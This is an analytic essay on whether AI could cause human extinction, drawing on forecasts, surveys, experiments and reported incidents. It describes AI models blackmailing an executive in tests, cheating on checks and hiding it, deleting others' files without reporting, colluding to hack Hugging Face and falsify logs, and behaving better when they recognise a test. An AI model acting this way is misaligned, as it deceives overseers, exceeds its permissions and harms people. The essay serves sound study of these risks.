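People can sometimes check a prediction of extinction without waiting to see whether it comes true. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski gives an example in *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk on his website Idle Words. Before American physicists tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, someone asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made enough other nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread through all the air on Earth. The physicists calculated that it would not. Ceglowski says they trusted the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

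Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a summary of the calculations that three Manhattan Project scientists wrote in 1946, after the test. Their method was to compare how fast hot air gains energy and how fast it loses it:

safety factor = energy lost as radiation / energy released by fusion

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than the reactions can heat it, and the fire goes out. The scientists did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that every collision in which two nuclei touched would cause a reaction, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most productive kind.

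Even then, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees, but heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely using up more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive. The bomb tested in 1945 contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The scientists still thought their argument was complicated and short of experimental support, and recommended further work.

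Nothing comparable exists for AI. The nearest thing to a safety factor is what Sienicki and Sienicki call the capability-control gap, the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can do to monitor, restrict and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate the gap. The physicists also agreed on the mechanism and were unsure only about some of the numbers, whereas AI researchers disagree about the mechanism itself, including whether training tends to produce hidden goals.

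Assuming the worst doesn't help with AI either. The physicists' result was reassuring because they calculated that the fire would still go out even when they assumed the worst about everything they didn't know. With AI, whether someone concludes that it kills everyone depends on whether they assume the worst or the best about its abilities and goals, so neither conclusion is informative.

Experts who know the relevant laws can also miscalculate. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, mainly because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

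### One try

Without such laws, developers have to rely on experiments, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the decisive experiment is too dangerous to run. In a passage of their book that Barnett and colleagues quote, they separate the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second.

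Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends this argument at length. He says he never meant that people can learn nothing from weaker AI; he asks whether they can learn enough. An AI that reasons correctly will know whether it is strong enough to win, and no safe test can reproduce the situation of an AI that knows it can. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether he is fit to look after a billion.

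His main examples are space probes. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapour had leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience of earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers on Earth and knew all the relevant physics, but it had never put this particular probe through eleven months in space.

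Engineers built another probe, Viking 1, to receive new software by radio so that they could correct it after launch. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another update. The accident is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to control AI through feedback, because an AI that resisted changes to its goals would also disable the means of correcting it.

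These examples show that projects with only one try often fail, but they don't show how likely this one is to fail. Viking 1 landed safely on its first attempt and worked for six years, although NASA had designed it to last 90 days. Yudkowsky would answer, correctly, that NASA understood its probes far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI. Our poorer understanding of AI makes success less likely, but we don't know by how much.

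### Learning in small steps

Gradualists reply that there will be no sharp line between the time before AI could take over and the time after. Barnett and colleagues point out that Microsoft cannot be switched off like a simple tool, but it could not take over the world either. They expect AI systems to go through a similar middle stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can find and fix problems. OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as people found and fixed problems, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

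In another version of the reply, AI does much of the work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that people need to align only systems about as capable as themselves. Those systems could then build slightly more capable successors that they could still trust, and so on. How well this works depends on whether mistakes accumulate. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on the right goals, all 20 generations will succeed about 82% of the time. If the chance is 95%, they will all succeed about 36% of the time. The odds would be much better if each generation could also detect and repair the mistakes of the one before, but mistakes that damaged the ability to detect mistakes would remain.

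Yudkowsky answers that gradual change can still be too fast to learn from. German troops crossed into France one battalion after another in 1940, but the French could not rebuild their defences between one battalion and the next. Microsoft is reassuring partly because it depends on employees, customers and courts, and an AI might come to depend on people much less. But Barnett and colleagues are right that a middle range will probably exist, and Yudkowsky's examples don't show how long it will last.

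Several comments on Yudkowsky's essay describe the dispute as being about how much of what people learn from weak AI will carry over to strong AI. Researchers could gather evidence on this by taking a safety method that works on one generation of models, publicly predicting how well it will work on the next, and then counting the failures. It would strengthen the gradualists' case if methods generally carried over, or failed mildly enough that people had time to repair them, and Yudkowsky's case if methods that had passed every test suddenly failed on a more capable model.

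But a good record would be less reassuring than it sounds. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% per step. Even that calculation assumes that the next step is like the previous ten, and Yudkowsky denies this about the step that matters most.

A failed takeover attempt would be more informative. A commenter on *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* argues that an AI with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to replace it soon. People who survived the attempt would have strong evidence that AI can develop goals that conflict with ours, and they could study the AI responsible. But the commenter adds that an AI almost certain to succeed would still be in a new situation. And if no attempt came, we could not tell whether the AI systems were harmless or waiting for a better chance.

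### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

Even when both sides accept the same evidence, they can draw very different conclusions from it. Suppose Anna and Ben both think the extinction claim has a 20% chance of being true, and researchers then catch a leading AI model trying to avoid being shut down. Both think this finding had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true. They disagree about how likely it was if the claim is false. Anna says 0.6, because models learn from human writing, which is full of robots that resist being switched off. Ben says 0.1, because he would expect a harmless model to accept shutdown. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

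P(claim | finding) = 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × P(finding if false))

| | Probability of the finding if the claim is false | Belief before | Belief after the finding | Belief if researchers had looked and found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | 20% | 27% | 6% |
| Ben | 0.1 | 20% | 69% | 3% |

Anna hardly changes her mind, while Ben now thinks the claim is probably true. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and arguing about whether the finding was genuine would not resolve their disagreement.

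Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the same evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing, cheating and flattering their users, and regard them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues don't deny that these things happened, but argue that they are all distinctly human behaviours, which one would expect from a machine trained on human writing whether or not it will ever be dangerous.

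The last column of the table shows what each of them must concede to the other side. Anyone who would become more worried after a bad result has to become less worried after a good one, provided the test could have gone either way. Someone who expects a dangerous AI to pass every test can consistently ignore good results, but has to admit that those results don't support the extinction claim either, and should say in advance which results would count.

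### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, with funding from Open Philanthropy, tried to find observations that would bring the two camps together. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI, whom Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community had suggested. For eight weeks the participants read, discussed the subject online and by video, and looked for cruxes, which are short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

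The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, a narrower definition than Bostrom's followers usually use. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but not entirely because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out.

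One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would give sceptics the real-world demonstration they wanted, and years without one would reassure concerned participants. Yet the institute calculated that the answer would, on average, reduce the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the groups by only about one point.

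An average can hide large changes of mind. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and considers a question with a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would cut the estimate to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%, so this person might change their mind a great deal but probably won't. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power, so a result that persuaded one group might not persuade the other.

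Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also had similar expectations about AI's abilities at work. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

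The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand-year period. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause human extinction, a halving of the population, or very low well-being was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. This category is broader than extinction, so the sceptics had not adopted MIRI's view. But it suggests that the groups disagree less about whether AI could eventually go badly wrong than about how soon and how completely.

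The project involved only 22 people, whom the institute had chosen because they disagreed, and it took place when AI was far less capable than it is now. Its failure to get them to agree doesn't show that no evidence could. By 2030, most of the short-term questions will have answers that show which group forecast the early years better. The institute leaves open how far that group should be trusted about 2100. Some of the sceptics thought people could act before they agreed. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

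## What do tests and incidents with present AI systems show?

Researchers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over, but they can watch what today's models do when following the rules would mean failing at a task. The results bear mainly on the second premise of the extinction argument, that an AI may have goals that conflict with human ones. Most of the evidence comes from invented scenarios and routine tests, but since July 2026 it has included an attack on a real company.

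### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in 2025, tested 16 models from several developers by having them handle the email of fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. In other scenarios, models leaked secrets or took actions that could have led to someone's death.

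*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's report. Models from every major developer in the experiment did such things at least some of the time when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, but said it knew of no such case in real use.

### What went wrong with talking apes

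*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Excitement about such results ended after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. One of Nim's "sentences" used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange.

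Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming AI has repeated several of these mistakes. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in words such as "pretend" and "willing". In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

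The blackmail scenario has a similar weakness. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in such a story to an actor playing a gangster, whose violence on stage doesn't predict how he behaves at home. As a control, they suggest giving a model two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, to see whether it wavers as much as it does between finishing its work and shutting down. If it does, the shutdown result reflects the conflict between instructions rather than a drive to survive.

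These criticisms are a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast of how often models will blackmail people. But they are less reassuring about safety, because a model with access to a real company's email could send a threat while playing a role, and the threat would do the executive who received it just as much harm. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

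Controls matter because they measure how often a harmless model would produce the same result, which is what Anna and Ben disagreed about in the earlier example.

### Experiments with controls

Much of this criticism does not apply to some later studies. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) registered 17 experiments in advance and ran them on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid varied its contents.

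| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with a notice that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| A new problem, after an empty record on an earlier one | 32% |
| A cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
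| No cheating neighbour, in the same networks | 2% |

In some of the experiments, Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, so the label must have caused any difference in how often agents copied it. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", and most copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". The experiments also don't depend on a story about an affair, or on any view about what a model wants.

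Another weakness is that people or language models usually judge whether an agent has cheated, and both can be wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Researchers can also use these tasks to test whether a warning against one kind of cheating prevents kinds it doesn't mention.

Neither approach provides the missing theory. An agent may cheat because it has a lasting goal of getting a high score, or because it imitates whatever it has just seen. Vaid's results fit imitation well. The difference matters because the extinction argument requires lasting goals.

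### How often do models cheat?

Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. Cheating meant breaking those rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that was not the target. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than others, and AISI concludes that the details of training have a large influence. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

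The widest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security start-up launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

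| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

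The differences between models are far too large to be chance, and they suggest that capable models don't inevitably cheat a lot. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, are among the seven models that cheat least. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, though no model in AISI's tests avoided it entirely.

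The better developers may have produced models that are less inclined to cheat in general, or models that have learned to avoid only the kinds of cheating that testers look for. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train a model on them but doesn't rule out training on similar items. Summerfield and colleagues mention a study in which researchers monitored models' written reasoning to prevent cheating, and the models apparently learned to leave their intentions out of it.

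Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on another. Faisal notes that the ranking changes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest against these attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it counted, but still warns against treating its figures as absolute claims about how any model behaves.

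Cheating also happens outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated about 41% of them as doing no real damage and 3.4% as severe, which suggests that most of the misbehaviour is a nuisance so far. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post when something goes wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how common such behaviour is.

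Deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than killing everyone, but there is some evidence that one kind of misbehaviour can lead to another. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, and the attackers got into its servers.

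These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the permitted way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and hoped data stored at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. Stealing answers seems to have been a lesser aim. Some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

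The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in anyway, partly to help the others. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. According to a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* at the forum LessWrong, one agent that refused had reasoned that the activity was malicious.

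This is the clearest real example so far of instrumental convergence. Nobody gave the agents the goal of acquiring allies, internet access or other people's passwords. They sought these because they were useful for getting a pass mark. However, agents that ruin their own chances for the sake of a group don't seem determined to survive. This is consistent with instrumental convergence if they were pursuing the group's success, but it means we shouldn't expect every AI to resist being shut down.

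The incident is weaker evidence about AI models in general than the numbers make it seem, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they took orders from each other. Agents that found the message board were usually already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure can't show how strongly the board itself influenced them. Vaid's experiments are better evidence on that point.

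The inquiry also had limits. OpenAI set the inquiry's period and could remove non-public information from the report, which drew criticism on LessWrong, although the investigators say that every important omission is marked. The records were so long that the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

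They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants investigators to answer both questions after such incidents, and to establish whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The answers would be more useful for assessing the extinction argument than an exact count of the messages.

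### A warning or a mistake?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) treat the attack as part of a wider pattern. They write that over the summer, swarms of agents chose leaders, argued, gathered resources and sacrificed themselves for one another. They also borrow the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of a series of secret AI "civilizations". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get.

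Others see an ordinary engineering failure. The specialists who spoke to ABC News blamed badly chosen rewards and lax security. The programmer Armin Ronacher writes more generally in *P(doom)* (2026) that present systems may be annoying but that people can turn them off once they find them. He doesn't think we are anywhere close to agents that hack into a company's computers and copy themselves elsewhere to survive.

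Ronacher is right that this attack was nowhere near a takeover. But people have to notice that agents are attacking before they can turn them off, and he thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic run so many agents that they can fail to see what the agents are doing. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, two months before the attack. Wijk and colleagues think hostile activity fell on 12 July mainly because many agents had reached the end of their runs and because the agents lacked useful results. The drop is therefore poor evidence that people can stop such an attack.

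The engineering explanation also covers more cases than its supporters might like, because developers can remove impossible tasks from a benchmark, but customers will always ask for things that turn out to be impossible. When a configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. In August, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during British tests. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) likewise reports that both companies' agents had hacked into other companies from supposedly secure environments.

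The summer's incidents are fairly strong evidence that developers can't yet reliably get capable agents to pursue the intended goals. But the agents mostly seem to have been trying to pass a test. An AI with that goal might do a lot of damage in the process, but it wouldn't obviously have a reason to keep control of the world afterwards.

### Reducing known failures

There is also evidence that AI can help fix such problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten failures in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, and aimed to improve several safety scores at once without making the model less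 capable.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had not used in development, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests, and the best AI methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the results.

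The comparison was a little unfair to the people, who had only one attempt at designing a method. More importantly, the improvements carried over to new tests and larger models. The gradualists' hope of aligning each generation of AI with help from the one before depends on this. But a factor of 4.7 is a modest step, and researchers already knew how to measure all the failures.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how AIs doing alignment research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs would notice, even if none of the AIs was trying to deceive anyone. Much of this research involves judgements that nobody can easily check, such as whether a set of tests covers the dangers that matter. If the errors went unnoticed, people would be confident that they had aligned the next model when they had not. Failing to find a solution would be safer, because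 people would know they didn't have one.

### Models that recognise tests

All of these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study in which models read transcripts and did better than chance at judging whether each came from a test or from real use. They object that this doesn't show that a model can tell when it is itself being tested. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without detecting whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

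A test can mislead even if the model knows nothing about itself. If the model has learned to behave better in situations that resemble tests, its score will be too good. Anthropic found a difference of this kind in the blackmail experiment. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test.

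Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and as usual when it doesn't. If it recognises a share d of tests, then

measured failure rate = (1 − d) × true failure rate

If a model fails 10% of the time in real use, but recognises 95% of tests and never fails the ones it recognises, its measured failure rate would be 0.5%. If developers then made it better at recognising tests, perhaps simply by making it more capable, that rate would fall while its behaviour in real use stayed the same.

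Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified their situation as a test, and they misbehaved to pass it. A model like that might behave better in real use, where there is often no score to maximize.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before release can detect an AI that misbehaves only in use. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that any such AI exists, or that it could always tell a test from real use. Testers can make the two harder to tell apart by using records of real tasks, and developers can monitor models after release. Both measures become more difficult as models get better at noticing details, and AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

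### From present models to superintelligence

If behaviour changes smoothly as AI becomes more capable, present tests are a useful guide. Developers can measure a failure, reduce it and check whether the next model is better, as Anthropic's seems to be. But the failures found in present tests should also persist in more capable models, as long as developers train models to get high scores.

But a lower failure rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. An agent that cheats on 0.8% of its tasks will cheat on 8,000 of every million. AISI points out that the consequences could grow even at the same rate, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect. If a single failure could be fatal, as in the argument that safety methods must work the first time, even a very low rate might be too high.

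Smooth change is also far from certain, because a model's behaviour depends on what it can do in a given situation. The agents in the July attack were no more intelligent on the 11th than on the 8th, but they had found one another, and within three days hundreds of them were attacking a company. In Vaid's networks, the same models cheated 2% or 44% of the time depending on their neighbours. Testing the agents one at a time would have given a developer little warning of either result.

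This gives some support to MIRI's view that an AI with a real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different situation from one without. It doesn't show that the AI would try to take over, since an AI can gain new options without behaving differently, and at least one agent refused to join the attack. Researchers could learn more by using tests on single agents to predict how a group will behave, and then checking those predictions. They can't easily do the same for a takeover, because a very capable model would be hard to fool into thinking it could win.

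## How far can estimates of the risk be trusted?

Neither theory nor experiment has settled the extinction claim, so many people in the debate state their own probability for it, which they call p(doom). These figures reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him and, in a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade".

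The best-known surveys come from Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. Their 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*).

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists the median answers. The table shows them beside some individual estimates.

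| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (2024 survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date given | Over half said at least 10% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts (tournament) | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| General existential-risk experts (tournament) | Extinction | 2100 | Median 4.75% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction | 2036 | More than 10% |
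| Scott Alexander | Extinction | No date given | 20–33% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | No date given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given | 25% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI kills everyone | No date given | About 80% |

These figures are hard to compare. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most people survive. Hubinger's estimate is lower than Hinton's upper figure but covers only ten years. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54%, more than a hundred times the superforecasters' median. Hubinger may instead expect most of the danger to come early. Even one person's figure can vary with the source. Axios gives Hinton's range as 10–20%, while Alexander quotes him as saying 10–50% in 2023.

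### How the question changes the answer

Grace and her colleagues tested the effect of wording in their 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. They assigned each person at random to one of three questions about human extinction or similar disempowerment. Everyone also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

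| Question | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Will advances in AI cause it? | 5% | 47% |
| Will people's inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 10% | 51% |
| Will advances in AI cause it within 100 years? | 5% | 41% |
| Will the long-run effect be extremely bad, such as extinction? | 5% | 38% |

The second question describes only one way the event in the first could happen, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median answer was twice as high. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, and it probably doubled the median only because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10. A headline that expert estimates had doubled could therefore rest on the answers of a few people in every hundred. The 2024 result is ambiguous in the same way, because "over half" is an increase if it refers to the first question but no clear change if it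 refers to the second.

Wording had a far larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Their median date was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better than people and 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation*, although an occupation is made up of tasks. People whose answers differ by 69 years depending on the wording don't have a precise forecast in mind, and there is little reason to think their forecasts about extinction are more precise.

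Researchers seem much less worried about extinction when they are asked open questions. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Karanam sees this as a corrective to media hype about extinction, but the result is compatible with Grace's. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can sensibly worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening.

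Researchers can also misreport a forecast after collecting it. An example appears in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of experts on AI progress. The institute had asked the panellists what share of them would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute changed the wording after critics, apparently including titotal, pointed out the mistake.

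### Who chooses to answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

Grace answers the first criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

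This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result. Even if every researcher who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, about 7% of those contacted would still have answered the first question with 10% or more. But the same finding makes the median a less useful guide to the risk. If people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, their expertise in AI may have contributed little to that answer.

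In a more extreme case, Kestin and Soares (2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) surveyed people who had come to Harvard to hear Soares speak about his book, and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because respondents chose from wide bands and most stayed in the same one. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. An hour of discussion evidently had a large effect on newcomers, whereas few of the tournament's participants changed their minds after months of argument.

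Some commentators suspect that AI companies' employees give high estimates to advertise their products, and Hubinger gave his weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Alexander replies that the surveyed researchers are mostly academics, and that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He makes a convincing case that these people believe what they say, but their estimates can still be wrong.

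### The case against using the figures

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore all these estimates because nobody has a good basis for them, which makes them "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event.

Most risk estimates come from a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. None of these can show how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

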